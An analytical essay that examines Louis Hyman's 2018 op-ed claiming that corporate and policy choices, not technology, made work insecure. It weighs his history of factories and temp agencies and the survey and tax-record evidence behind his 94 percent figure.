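# Louis Hyman's 2018 op-ed "It's Not Technology That's Disrupting Our Jobs"

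## What the op-ed argued

"It's Not Technology That's Disrupting Our Jobs" is an essay by the American historian Louis Hyman, published in the New York Times on August 18, 2018. He argued that insecure work in the United States came from decisions by companies and policymakers, and that apps such as the ride-hailing service Uber only took advantage of a change that had been going on for decades. Much of the public debate at the time was about machines taking people's jobs, and Hyman was challenging that focus.

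Hyman adapted the essay from his book *Temp: How American Work, American Business, and the American Dream Became Temporary*, which came out three days later. The book's publisher, Penguin Random House (2018), similarly summarized its thesis as being that consultants and chief executives deliberately created the gig economy long before the digital revolution. Hyman was then at Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations. In *About Louis Hyman*, he describes himself as a historian of work and business, now at Johns Hopkins University, and mentions that he was once an associate at the management consultancy McKinsey. His time there is relevant because management consultants are among the people he holds responsible for making jobs less secure.

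### Employees, temps, contractors and platform workers

The gig economy is work done job by job, without a continuing employment relationship. Hyman uses the term for all such work, from day labor to adjunct teaching. Many people use it only for work found through apps, but his argument makes little sense with that narrower meaning.

A traditional employee has a continuing job on an employer's own payroll and earns a regular wage or salary. An independent contractor is self-employed and sells services to clients. The distinction matters in American law because minimum wage and overtime rules protect employees but not contractors. The government changes the dividing line from time to time. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a rule announced in November, bases the distinction on whether workers are in business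 for themselves or depend economically on a potential employer for work. It replaces a 2024 rule and closely resembles one from 2021. It does not change tax law or state law, so the same person can be a contractor for one purpose and an employee for another.

A temp works for a temp agency, which employs people and hires them out to other firms for limited periods. Temps are therefore usually employees, though not of the firm they are hired out to. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note* groups temps and independent contractors with two other kinds of worker under "alternative" arrangements. On-call workers, such as substitute teachers, come in only when needed. Contract-firm workers, such as many security guards, are on one company's payroll but usually work at a single customer's site.

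Platform work can fall into more than one of these categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024) describes it as short jobs or tasks found through a mobile app that connects workers with customers and arranges payment. That description does not establish whether the worker is an employee.

The Bureau measures temporary jobs separately from alternative arrangements. Someone a school hires for six months to cover a teacher's leave has a temporary job, but can be an ordinary employee of the school. A freelance bookkeeper who has served the same clients for twenty years is in an alternative arrangement, but the Bureau does not count that job as temporary. Hyman treats work outside traditional employment as insecure more or less by definition. It often is, but some of it is secure, and ordinary employees can have insecure jobs too.

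### The argument, step by step

Hyman began with the general historical claim that technology "does not usually drive social change". He argued that people first decide how to organize their world, and that technology comes later, speeding up the change and consolidating it.

His precedent was the 18th century. Before then, on his account, people worked where they lived, and cloth came from networks of farmers who spun and wove at home. Then manufacturers gathered workers under one roof, where they could divide the work and supervise it. Hyman calls this the industrious revolution, and he places it before the Industrial Revolution of steam engines and factory machinery. OnLabor (2018), a blog on labor law and unions, summarized the step that carries the argument: without the earlier change in how people worked, the new machines would have been of little use. A power loom does nothing for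 a family weaving in a cottage. (The economic historian Jan de Vries uses "industrious revolution" for something else, households working more for the market in order to buy more goods, and Hyman's version of the 18th century is open to question.)

Hyman then argued that a "second industrious revolution" has been under way since the 1970s. Employers moved away from secure wage work and came to rely more on day laborers, office temps, contractors, adjunct professors and others with 1099 income, the non-wage income that clients report to the US tax authority on Form 1099. The list is loose, since an office temp on an agency's payroll earns a wage, which is not 1099 income.

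The comparison with the 18th century is also narrower than it first appears, because it concerns only the order of events. If Hyman is right, employers in both periods reorganized workers before they brought in machines. But the earlier reorganization brought workers together in one place and put them on a wage, while the recent one has sent many of them out again and taken them off the payroll.

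Hyman then wrote that 94 percent of net new jobs over the previous ten years had appeared outside traditional employment, a figure that has not held up. If an economy ends a decade with 50 more jobs than it started with, and 47 of the 50 are contract or temp jobs, the net share is 94 percent, even if employers also filled thousands of ordinary payroll vacancies during the decade. Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2018), a short review of *Temp*, omitted the word "net" and gave 94 percent as the share of all American jobs created between 2005 and 2015, which is a much stronger claim.

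Hyman argued that Uber and TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs, built their businesses on an independent and insecure workforce that already existed. "Uber is a symptom, not a cause," he wrote. He explained this more fully in WhoWhatWhy's *Temp Work* (2018), a podcast interview released six days after the op-ed. People drive for Uber, he said, because companies like Starbucks and Walmart do not pay them enough or give them enough hours. He cited research by the bank JPMorgan Chase showing that people with access to gig work borrowed less, since they could cover a bad month by driving instead of running up credit card debt. He also said that a little over half of American families see their income swing by about 30 percent from month to month.

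This is a plausible account of why people sign up to drive. It also complicates the op-ed's argument, because baristas and shop assistants at those companies are mostly traditional employees. If they turn to Uber because of short hours and low pay, then much of the insecurity comes from within traditional employment, and counting the jobs outside it will miss that part.

Hyman argued that apps did not create the gig economy, because businesses could hire people by the day or the week long before anyone had a smartphone. His example was Manpower, a temp agency founded after the Second World War. By the late 1960s its chief executive, Elmer Winter, was already imagining an entirely temporary workforce, according to Publishers Weekly's review of Hyman's book *Temp*.

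After that, Hyman argues, executives came to see the firm in financial terms, as something to run for short-term profit, and began to see a permanent staff as a cost. According to the interview, most large American corporations in the 1960s were turning themselves into conglomerates by buying businesses of all kinds. The conglomerates did not become more profitable, and the trend collapsed around 1969. Consultants and business gurus then offered shaken executives a different model, the lean corporation, which keeps few permanent staff and brings in other labor as needed. Job security became "a problem to be solved rather than a virtue to be embraced".

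Hyman closed by saying that insecurity is a choice. In his view, corporations and policymakers, not algorithms, decided the nature of work, and they can change it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The op-ed combines three claims, about timing, cause and what people can still do. A reader can accept any one of them without the others.

Hyman claims that companies reorganized work before the technology arrived. The dates clearly support him on Uber, but less so on technology in general. Computers reached offices well before the 1970s, and the contents list of *Temp* in Rider University's library catalog has a chapter called "Office automation and technology consulting" before the one on the fall of the American corporation. The claim that Uber did not cause the change is much narrower than the headline's claim about technology.

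Hyman argues that decisions, not technology, caused the change. Having the order of events right does not prove this, since some other pressure, most obviously foreign competition, could have pushed companies the same way. In the interview, Hyman first listed foreign competition among the things that people wrongly blame, but later called globalization "an important part of this story".

A deeper difficulty is that decisions and technology can both cause the same change. A manager who replaces staff with contractors has made a decision, but if cheap computing made the contractors easy to find and supervise, technology is also a cause. Separating their effects would require comparing firms or countries that had the same technology but different laws, owners or unions.

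Hyman's claim about choice, that insecurity can be avoided, matters most for policy, and it can be true even if he is wrong about both timing and cause. Even if apps had created a new class of insecure workers, governments could still give those workers health insurance, a pension or a minimum rate of pay. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, took roughly this approach in June 2026, when its conference adopted a convention on platform work without having to settle who or what caused the gig economy. According to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*, the convention covers both employees and self-employed platform workers, and deals with pay, social security and the automated systems that manage workers. It binds only the countries that ratify it.

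A change that people chose can still be hard to undo. Hyman told WhoWhatWhy that executives are under constant pressure to cut their formal workforce, because investors value a company less the more full-time employees it has. An executive who went back to secure jobs when other companies did not would see the company's share price fall. So the choice, if there is one, probably belongs to legislatures or to many companies acting together, which makes policy important.

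Hyman blames policymakers as well as corporations, but he names no law, court ruling or government decision that produced insecure work. The rules on who counts as an employee are one obvious candidate. The omission may reflect his view of how law works. In the interview he pointed out that the auto workers who occupied General Motors plants in the 1930s were breaking the law, and that their power made the action legal afterwards. Hyman (2019) wrote in a Labor Day op-ed in the Los Angeles Times that workers need "new power, not laws". That position is coherent, but the 2018 op-ed still offers no evidence for its accusation against policymakers.

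### The earlier version in Pacific Standard

Hyman had used the same analogy before in *The Second Industrious Revolution*, written for a series on the future of work in the magazine *Pacific Standard*. There he told the same story of cottage weavers and supervised workshops, and also said that the reorganization of people mattered at least as much as the machines, but he drew a quite different conclusion. He thought the second industrious revolution might give workers back some of the control over their work that the first had taken away. He looked forward to home workshops with 3-D printers, small producers selling to the whole world, and office workers finding clients through better versions of oDesk, an online market for freelancers. He advised scholars and activists to stop fighting the new kind of work and to help people take advantage of it.

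Hyman also proposed a two-part program. The first part was a safety net that did not depend on having a job, with health insurance, education and perhaps a basic income, so that people could afford to take risks. He proposed to start paying for it with the tax benefits for home ownership, which he put at about $175 billion a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people with contingent and alternative work arrangements, July 2023* (2024) counts 11.9 million people whose main job was independent contracting. The money would come to nearly $15,000 a year for each of them, or about $1,100 for every worker, which would cover little of the cost of health insurance.

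The second part was lending. Federal insurance makes home mortgages easy for banks to resell, which lets banks keep making new loans. Small-business loans are cumbersome to resell, so banks make fewer of them. Hyman wrote that the government's main small-business program accounted for only 0.65 percent of small loans, while financial institutions held $2.58 trillion in excess funds. He wanted the federal government to make business loans easy to resell, as it had done with mortgages.

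The op-ed is consistent with Hyman's other views on work. Kirkus Reviews (2018) called *Temp* "quietly hopeful", and in the interview that August Hyman still said that self-reliance is good for the soul and having a boss is not. He did not expect the postwar job to return and did not much want it to, because it had gone mostly to white men and had been tedious even for them. His other writing points toward making unsteady work safer, although someone who read only the op-ed could easily take "insecurity is a choice" as a call to restore steady employment.

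### How the essay circulated

The piece ran in the paper's Sunday Review section. OnLabor summarized the argument that weekend, including its conclusion that companies and policymakers have a choice. John Naughton, an Irish writer on technology, posted the lines about Uber and TaskRabbit as the *Quote of the Day* on his blog, Memex. History News Network, a site for writing by historians, also carried the piece. On August 26, the technology news forum Slashdot quoted the opening claims about technology and social change in a post with the op-ed's title, which drew 128 comments.

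## The historical evidence: factories and temp agencies

A Slashdot commenter disputed Hyman's claim that manufacturers gathered cloth workers under one roof before there was any factory machinery. "This. Didn't. Happen," the commenter replied, adding that "industrious revolution" meant something else. The commenter was right about the term, but the claim about workshops is harder to judge, because some manufacturers did gather hand workers, and economic historians have argued for decades about how much that mattered.

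### What "industrious revolution" means

Before the factories, much English cloth came from the putting-out system. A merchant bought raw wool or cotton, took it to households to spin, took the yarn to other households to weave, and sold the cloth. The workers generally owned their wheels and looms and decided when to work. According to the economist Richard Langlois in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organization* (1996), merchants gained cheap rural labor, since farming left people with spare time in some seasons, and had few fixed costs to cover when demand fell. But workers could steal some of the material, and merchants found it hard to raise output quickly.

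Hyman wrote in the op-ed that home workers worked on their own and shared directly in the profits of their efforts. That was true of some, but many were independent in name only, long before they worked in factories. The historian Maxine Berg's *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (1988) describes Lancashire cotton households that could deal with several small competing merchants. It also describes outworkers whose debts tied them to a single master, and nailmakers who in 1655 called the ironmongers they worked for "Egyptian Taskmasters".

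The commenter relied on de Vries (1994), who defined the "industrious revolution" in *The Industrial Revolution and the Industrious Revolution* as a change within households. Families put more of their labor into earning money and spent the money on goods they had previously made themselves or done without. Typically, a mother and children might take in spinning, and the family would then buy cloth and candles from a shop. In *The modern consumer, the household and the market*, de Vries (2011) credits the historian Akira Hayami with coining the term to describe Japan. He also places the change in northwestern Europe and colonial North America about a century before the new factories.

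None of this requires an employer to gather or supervise anyone. Macmillan's *The Industrious Revolution*, a textbook passage, treats the spread of cottage industry as one sign of the industrious revolution, whereas Hyman says the industrious revolution ended cottage industry. Leonard Rosenband, a historian of papermaking and one of the concept's critics, includes paid work outside the home in his summary of de Vries in *The Industrious Revolution*, so some of these people may well have worked in shops. Still, Hyman told his readers that "historians call" the gathering of workers the industrious revolution, but de Vries, the historian most associated with the term, does not use it that way.

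### Workshops and machines

The order of the inventions helps show whether the workshops came before the machines. James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built his first spinning jenny in 1764, according to Berg. It let one person spin many threads at once, and the early models, with 12 to 16 spindles, fitted in a cottage. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, another spinning machine, in 1769, and opened a water-powered mill for it at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom only in 1785, and power looms needed decades of improvement before they displaced most hand weavers.

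Spinning moved into mills well before weaving did. Hyman places the Industrial Revolution in the 19th century and uses the power loom as his example, leaving out the spinning mills of the 1770s, where the workers and the machines arrived together.

Spinning machines also created more work at home. Before them, Langlois notes, supplying one handloom could take five or more spinners. Once yarn was plentiful, merchants could employ many more weavers, most of whom worked in their own houses. One local history dates the busiest years of handloom cotton weaving in Rossendale, a Lancashire district, to 1815–1830, about half a century after the jenny. This is a problem for Hyman's argument, since most weavers had not yet moved into workshops when Cartwright designed a machine to replace them. It also contradicts the idea that machinery always draws workers into factories, since spinning machines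 increased work at home for two generations.

Hyman is right that a power loom would have been useless to farmers weaving at home, but this does little to show that factories came first. If a loom needs a water wheel or a steam engine, that need is itself a reason to build a factory.

### Marglin, Landes and the purpose of the factory

Hyman could have found better support in the economist Stephen Marglin's 1974 essay "What Do Bosses Do?", which began the modern debate. An abridged version, *The Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production*, argues that factories succeeded because they gave owners control over when and how hard people worked, and that better machinery had little to do with it.

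His argument depends on the difference between lower costs and better technology. Suppose a weaver at home makes 8 yards of cloth a day for 8 pence. Under an overseer, the same weaver works longer and makes 12 yards for 10 pence. The cost of a yard falls from 1 penny to about 0.83 of a penny because the owner gets more work for each penny of wages, although the loom is no better and the weaver no more skilled. A factory could therefore undersell home weavers without being technically more efficient.

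Marglin's best evidence comes from cases where cottages and factories used the same equipment. Wool spinners used the jenny in both well into the 19th century. Benjamin Gott, a Yorkshire manufacturer who opened his factory in 1793, ran his spinning and weaving rooms without power for 25 years and apparently made a satisfactory profit. Some owners of handloom sheds had 150 or 200 looms, and newspaper notices suggest that such sheds existed in the 1780s.

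Marglin also points to a spinning machine, similar in its essentials to Arkwright's, that John Wyatt and Lewis Paul developed about thirty years earlier. Their business failed. When Wyatt visited a Northampton mill using the machine in 1743, he found only four frames regularly at work, because there were seldom enough hands for a fifth. The managers hung up handkerchiefs as prizes for the girls who spun the most. Marglin concludes that the hard part was getting people to work regular hours. He may be right, but no model of the machine survives, so it is difficult to rule out the possibility that it did not work very well.

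The evidence is also weak on how common the hand workshops were. Marglin admits that he found no comprehensive figures, and according to the history of cotton weaving he relies on, the sheds were never close to being the main form of organization. He shows that some owners gathered workers without new machines, but not that the whole industry had to pass through this stage, which is what Hyman meant by a "necessary precondition".

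The economic historian David Landes replied in 1986 with "What Do Bosses Really Do?" Landes agreed that employers wanted more control, but thought this was not enough to make factories succeed. He argued that home production was so cheap that factories could not compete with it until they had power-driven equipment. In a passage Langlois quotes, Landes attributes the British factory's success to "the muscle: the machines and the engines".

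The argument depends on whether a supervised workshop could compete with cottages that used the same hand tools. Gott's profits suggest that it could. But Gott also used steam on the site to prepare the wool and finish the cloth, so his hand-powered rooms never had to be profitable on their own. Marglin answers that these had been separate trades, and that Gott could have sent the spinning and weaving out to cottages if that had been cheaper. I think this is a fair reply in Gott's case, but one successful manufacturer is weak evidence when most of the industry's weaving stayed at home.

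Berg thinks both men simplify. Her account of the water frame is the best evidence that a business decision shaped the factory. Arkwright's original machine was small and had a handle. A replica in London's Science Museum spins well by hand, and one writer she quotes concludes that families could have used the machine at home, like the jenny. But they could also have secretly copied it there, which would have made the patent worthless. Arkwright's partnership therefore licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill. By the time a court overturned the patent in 1785, nobody thought of the water frame as a cottage machine.

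This comes close to showing what Hyman needed to show, that owners chose the mill and the technology did not dictate it. But the owners were deciding how to profit from a new machine, so technology still played a part. After 1785 anyone was free to sell a cottage version of the machine, but nobody succeeded with one. This suggests that large mills had cost advantages by then, whatever the reason for the first mills.

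International differences also count against a purely technological explanation. Berg reports that on the eve of the French Revolution, England had 20,000 jennies and about 200 Arkwright-type mills, while France had fewer than 900 jennies and eight mills. The French knew about the machines, so invention alone was not enough to spread them. Lower wages may have made them less worth buying in France.

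Langlois offers a third explanation, the growth of the market. When demand is large and steady, it pays to buy expensive equipment, which makes slack work costly. In the simple model he uses, the most a firm can pay a worker is *w = ve − F*, where *e* is the worker's effort, *v* is the value of each unit of effort, and *F* is the cost of the equipment the worker ties up. Better machinery raises both *v* and *F*. If *v* is 1 penny at a handloom and 3 pence at a powered machine, a worker who slackens by 4 units costs the firm 4 pence at the loom and 12 pence at the machine, so an overseer who costs 6 pence per worker is worth hiring only in the mill. Langlois acknowledges that mill owners could instead measure the yarn each person spun and pay by the piece, which would discourage slacking without an overseer. But his broader point about steady demand and fixed costs is useful and also applies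 to the 20th century.

### Manpower's unpopular offer

Hyman's second case is the temp agency. Elmer Winter, a Milwaukee lawyer, needed someone to type a Supreme Court brief, according to *Just How Precarious Is the US Economy?*, Jacobin's review of *Temp*. No employment agency would supply a secretary for a single job, so he and his law partner started Manpower, a company that would. *What Happened to All the Good Jobs?*, The Nation's review, dates its founding to 1948.

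Winter first sold temps as emergency help who would cover for a secretary on vacation or deal with a rush of paperwork. They supposedly threatened nobody's job, because they were women working only for extra money. The agencies sent them out in white gloves. Hyman found reason to doubt that temps worked only for extras in Manpower's own surveys, which showed that their husbands did not earn much more than they did. In the 1970s 9to5, an organization of working women, reported that a temp's pay was often her "bread and butter, not pin money".

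Winter made a harsher case to employers. According to The Nation, he argued that temps were cheaper because they got no benefits and expected no raises, and that a company could replace any temp who made a mistake. Permanent staff, he said, would then have to work just as hard to keep their jobs. This pitch supports Hyman's account of what Manpower was selling, but it is weaker evidence of why companies bought it.

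Hyman wrote in the op-ed that by the end of the 1950s Winter saw Manpower's future in replacing entire workforces. (Publishers Weekly dates this to the late 1960s, which looks too late because Kirkus Reviews describes a 1958 speech in which Winter told executives that lifetime employment was ending.) Nearly all the Fortune 500 companies already used his services, and he could show them that temps would be cheaper, but few accepted his offer. Hyman argues that, with the Depression still in memory, companies valued the "moral compact between employer and employee" above higher profits.

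Hyman's book gives a less sentimental explanation. As The Nation summarizes it, postwar manufacturers had put huge sums into factories that took years to pay off, and a strike could ruin them. "Whatever labor cost," Hyman writes, "it cost less than the machines going idle." General Motors signed a five-year agreement with the auto workers' union in 1950, with health insurance and cost-of-living raises, and acknowledged that labor peace was good for management. Langlois's point about fixed costs applies here too, in a different century. If expensive machinery made steady workers worth paying for, technology was one reason postwar jobs were secure.

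The compact was also narrower than the op-ed implies. Electronics companies never adopted it. They used subcontractors, who paid immigrants very little to assemble circuit boards by hand, sometimes screwing in components with their fingernails. The book's explanation is partly technological: the products changed too quickly for the companies to automate most of the work. So insecure work was common in the years when supposedly no company accepted Winter's offer, though mostly among women and immigrants.

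### What the delay proves

In the op-ed, Hyman suggested that hiring a temp through a smartphone app is not much easier than hiring one by telephone was in 1950. He concluded from the example of Manpower that, since companies had the technology to hire temps for decades before they used it widely, something other than the technology must have changed.

That inference does show that the telephone and the temp agency were not enough to make companies replace their staff, but cheaper coordination may still have had an effect later. A company will switch to temps when the savings exceed all the costs of switching, including finding people, training them, checking their work and risking a strike. If the savings are 10 percent of the wage bill and those costs come to 15 percent, the company keeps its staff. Either a weaker union or better software might bring the costs down to 8 percent, and the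 company would then switch.

The telephone comparison also suits some work better than others. An agency can easily fill a week's typing job by phone, but arranging thousands of ten-minute car rides that way is harder. Another Slashdot commenter pointed out that without its technology Uber would have needed call centers and dispatchers, like a taxi company. Uber may well have drawn on people whose work was already insecure, as Hyman says, while also making possible a kind of job-by-job work that had not been practical before.

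### Consultants, crises and the 1970s

In Hyman's account, executives changed how they thought about the corporation in the 1970s. After the conglomerates collapsed, management consultants persuaded executives to adopt the lean corporation, and *Temp* gives a large role to McKinsey, Hyman's former employer. McKinsey's consultants moved from project to project and expected little job security. Under the firm's "up or out" rule, associates who were not promoted within a few years had to leave, and in the 1960s only 17 percent of those hired after business school became partners. Hyman argues that the consultants, most of whom could expect another good job, recommended much the same working life for people who could not.

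The advice matched what the temp agencies were selling. Kelly proposed a "core and ring", with a small permanent staff surrounded by temps who came and went with the business cycle. Hewlett-Packard, once committed to job security, set up its own pool of temps called Flex Force. The Nation reports that 90 percent of American businesses used temps by 1988, although a company that hired one receptionist for a week would count toward that figure. The review calls the history "persuasive and richly detailed", and Truthdig's *The Permanent Temp Economy* calls Hyman "thorough and fair-minded". Both assess the book, which has far more evidence than the op-ed.

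Before giving Hyman's explanation, Jacobin sets out the more familiar one, which is economic pressure. In this account, the oil crisis and stagflation cut into profits in the 1970s, and companies responded by attacking the unions. Global competition and new technology did further damage in the 1980s. Hyman objects that businesses were undermining steady work well before then, and Winter's career supports him. But in his 1958 speech Winter, whom Hyman presents as the prophet of temporary work, himself predicted that economic pressures, namely rising labor costs and the need to compete globally, would end secure jobs.

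The delay is also a problem for Hyman's argument. If companies' failure to use temps in the 1950s shows that the technology was not enough, the same is true of the idea. Winter had urged it on large companies for more than a decade, but they became receptive only after the conglomerates failed and the economy turned bad. This suggests that consultants influenced how companies responded to the pressure more than whether they responded.

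Foreign competition cannot explain all insecure work. Hyman's list of insecure workers includes adjunct professors, but American universities were not competing with Japanese ones for students. Most universities also have no shareholders, so the financial view of the corporation does not explain the adjuncts very well either. A proper test would compare industries exposed to imports with sheltered ones, and companies that hired consultants with similar companies that did not. *Temp* shows that executives had alternatives and argued about them, but its history cannot separate the effects of foreign competition from those of the financial view.

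Jacobin's reviewer had a more basic doubt about whether temporary work had spread enough to need this much explanation. Hyman's answer in the book is that "you don't need to replace everybody to make the rest insecure." Permanent employees who work beside a temp know that a temp could replace them, and may not ask for a raise. That could be true even if temps remained a small part of the workforce, but testing it requires evidence about the pay and security of permanent employees rather than the records of temp agencies and consultants.

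## Surveys and tax records: how many jobs had changed

Hyman's claim that 94 percent of net new jobs lay outside traditional employment comes from an online survey by the economists Lawrence Katz of Harvard and Alan Krueger of Princeton. They later concluded that they had greatly overestimated the change. In government surveys, about 10 percent of American workers have an alternative work arrangement as their main job, roughly the same share as in 1995. Tax records show more growth, mostly in small side incomes.

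### Where the 94 percent came from

The Bureau of Labor Statistics last ran its survey of alternative work arrangements in 2005 and had lacked the money to repeat it. To fill the gap, Katz and Krueger (2016), in *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, put similar questions to the American Life Panel, a standing group of people who answer online surveys for the research organization RAND. They invited 6,028 people in October and November 2015. Of the 3,850 who answered, 2,194 had worked in the week covered by the survey. RAND had recruited some of the panel by calling random telephone numbers, but others came from an older internet panel or through people already taking part.

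Katz and Krueger weighted the answers to match the American workforce by age, sex, race, education and income, and gave the self-employed less weight because the panel had too many of them. They estimated that 15.8 percent of workers had an alternative arrangement as their main job, up from 10.7 percent in the Bureau's 2005 survey. All four kinds of work had grown. Independent contractors went from 6.9 to 8.4 percent of workers, and people supplied by contract firms from 1.4 to 3.1 percent. Only about 0.5 percent of workers found customers through an online platform such as Uber. That supports Hyman's view of the apps, since even this high estimate of the gig economy included very few people who used them.

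The 94 percent comes from combining these shares with total employment. Katz and Krueger put employment at 140.4 million in February 2005 and 149.4 million in November 2015, an increase of 9.1 million before rounding. Alternative arrangements covered 10.7 percent of the first total, or 15.0 million people, and 15.8 percent of the second, or 23.6 million. The difference is 8.6 million, which is 94 percent of 9.1 million. (In a draft from April 2016 they had used 10.1 percent for 2005, which made alternative arrangements responsible for slightly more than all the growth.)

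If the share rises from *s₀* to *s₁* while employment grows from *N₀* to *N₁*, alternative arrangements account for (*s₁N₁* − *s₀N₀*) / (*N₁* − *N₀*) of net growth. The decade included the Great Recession, so net growth was small, and a slight error in *s₁* has a large effect on the result. One percentage point of the 2015 workforce is about 1.5 million people, or 16 percent of net growth. Even a perfectly random sample of 2,194 workers would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, enough to move the 94 percent by about 25 points. *Explaining the Growth of the Alternative Workforce* (2016), a summary from NBER, the economics research organization that issued the paper, reports that Katz and Krueger warned that their small samples made the results suggestive rather than conclusive. Hyman repeated the 94 percent figure without the warning.

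### The 2019 revision

In January 2019, five months after the op-ed, Katz and Krueger's *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019) reduced their estimate of the rise from 5 percentage points to between 1 and 2. The Bureau had repeated its own survey in May 2017. Katz and Krueger applied nearly the same definitions to the Bureau's data as they had used in their own survey, and found 10.5 percent of workers in alternative arrangements, 5.3 points below their figure for 2015. They could explain a little over 4 points of the gap.

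The largest part, 2.1 points, came from the panel. About 13 percent of its workers had more than one job, compared with 5 percent in the government's monthly household survey, and people with several jobs are more likely to do contract or temporary work. The panel also seems to have had too many older self-employed people.

Another 1.5 points may come from who answered the questions. Everyone on the RAND panel answered for themselves, but in the Bureau's survey about half the answers come from someone else in the household, who may not know that a husband or daughter is a contractor. Katz and Krueger were less sure of this adjustment. People who freelance from home may be more likely to be in when the interviewer calls, in which case part of the difference is real.

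The remaining 0.6 points reflect a weaker job market in late 2015, when unemployment was 0.7 points higher than in May 2017. More people take alternative work when ordinary jobs are scarce.

The table below uses Katz and Krueger's employment totals to show how far the 94 percent figure falls with the smaller rise, but the calculation is not theirs.

| Rise in share, 2005–2015 | Alternative workers in 2015 | Added since 2005 | Share of net job growth |
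|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 million | 1.0 million | 11% |
| 1 point | 17.5 million | 2.5 million | 27% |
| 2 points | 19.0 million | 4.0 million | 43% |
| 5.1 points (original estimate) | 23.6 million | 8.6 million | 94% |

Alternative arrangements therefore probably supplied between a quarter and a little over two-fifths of net new jobs. That is still more than their share of existing jobs, so if the revised estimate is correct, Hyman was right that their share was growing. But most of the new jobs would have been in traditional employment, not in alternative arrangements as he wrote.

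Some of the coverage then went too far the other way. Katz and Krueger had found very few people making a living through apps such as Uber, but Sherman (2019), in the Fortune article *The Gig Economy Never Really Happened, Say the Economists Who Predicted It*, wrote that they had described such people. Sherman also quotes Krueger, who called the revised result "a modest rise".

### The government surveys

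Hyman could not have known about the revision, but the Bureau had published its 2017 results on June 7, 2018, ten weeks before his op-ed. They showed 10.1 percent of workers in alternative arrangements, down from 10.7 percent in 2005. Baker (2018), an economist writing in the Korean newspaper The Hankyoreh that June, pointed out that independent contractors had fallen from 7.4 to 6.9 percent of workers. He thought the drop was small enough to be measurement error, but that there was clearly "no explosion" in this kind of work.

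A fairer comparison uses years when jobs were equally easy to find. Unemployment averaged 4.3 percent at the time of the 1999 and 2001 surveys, the same as in May 2017. Katz and Krueger found that the share of workers in alternative arrangements rose from 9.5 to 10.5 percent between those dates. They also fitted a trend to all six of the Bureau's surveys from 1995 to 2017, adjusting for unemployment, and found an increase of 0.06 percentage points a year. Six surveys are not many for estimating a trend, but both methods give an increase of about one percentage point in 17 years.

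The next survey, in July 2023, again found little change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people with alternative and traditional work arrangements by contingent status* puts 16.3 million of 161.9 million workers (10.1 percent) in alternative arrangements. By the earlier calculation, these arrangements accounted for only about 6 percent of net job growth from 2005 to 2023. The bureau had slightly changed the questions, so the comparison is approximate. The bureau surveyed workers again in May 2025 and planned another round for July 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

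Within the total, the categories moved in different directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024) shows independent contractors rising from 6.9 percent of workers in 2017 to 7.4 percent in 2023, while temp agency workers fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent. The decline in temp agency work doesn't fit well with Hyman's history, which gives temp agencies a large part in the future of work.

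In the same release, only 4.1 percent of independent contractors had a job that was temporary or that they did not expect to last, compared with 55 percent of temps. Eighty percent of contractors preferred contracting to a traditional job. Hyman's description of alternative work as temporary and insecure therefore fits temps much better than contractors, who outnumber temps by more than twelve to one. Contractors working full time did earn less than traditional employees, with median earnings of $949 a week compared with $1,132, and contractors were less likely to have health insurance.

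The surveys could still miss much of what Hyman was describing. Baker thought the important change was that large companies were contracting out more of their work, often to smaller firms that paid less. Hospitals, for example, had contracted out their cleaning and cafeterias first, and later their emergency rooms. The Bureau's contract-firm category covers only people who usually work for a single customer. A hospital cleaner who moves to a cleaning company's payroll and works at several hospitals is therefore still counted as a traditional employee, despite having a different boss and perhaps a lower wage. So the lean corporation could become much more common without much change in the 10 percent figure.

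### One-third of workers, and half of young workers

Hyman also wrote that about one-third of workers, and half of young workers, took part in this alternative world of work. The source of these figures is unclear, but they are much too high to cover only main jobs. In Katz and Krueger's survey, the source of his 94 percent figure, only 6.4 percent of workers under 25 had an alternative arrangement as their main job, compared with 23.9 percent of those aged 55 to 75.

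A broad definition can produce shares of this size. *Understanding Nontraditional Work Arrangements and the Policy Landscape for Self-Employed Workers* (2023), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that about 39 percent of American workers do nontraditional work. But that figure includes people for whom the work is only a supplementary source of income. A teacher with a permanent job who edits one manuscript in the summer would count.

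Even with side incomes included, the tax records show a share smaller than a third. About 15 percent of the workforce had any 1099 income in 2016. That figure leaves out temps, on-call workers and contract-firm workers, who are mostly on a payroll and would add about 3 points. Some people are paid in cash and report nothing, but there would have to be a great many of them to bring the total to a third.

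### What the tax records add

Sole proprietors, including most independent contractors, report their business income on a tax form called Schedule C. Katz and Krueger found that the number of these forms rose from the equivalent of 12.9 percent of total employment in 2000 to 16.6 percent in 2016. Over the same years, the share of workers who reported in the monthly household survey that they were self-employed in an unincorporated business fell from 7.5 to 6.3 percent.

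Side work explains much of the difference, because the household figure covers only a person's main job while a tax return covers everything earned in a year. Katz and Krueger draw here on an October 2018 analysis of tax returns by the economist Brett Collins and colleagues, who attribute the growth in 1099 income to people who earned it on the side or earned little of it, often less than $2,500 a year. The share of workers whose main income came from self-employment and was at least $15,000, about a full year's pay at the minimum wage, had not noticeably risen since 2000.

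Household surveys also miss some side work. Katz and Krueger asked 2,291 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, whether they had held more than one job in the previous week. Of those who said no, 61 percent then reported a gig or other small paid job they had left out. People on a site for odd jobs are not typical workers, but the result makes it risky to treat the official decline in multiple job holding as proof that side work is disappearing.

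The tax analysis also provides a test of Hyman's claim that Uber is a symptom and not a cause. The share of the workforce with 1099 income rose from 12 percent in 2000 to 15.2 percent in 2016. Platform companies accounted for 1.2 points of that rise, or somewhat over a third, and for about half of the rise among people who filed tax returns. A large part of the growth therefore came from outside the platforms, as Hyman would expect.

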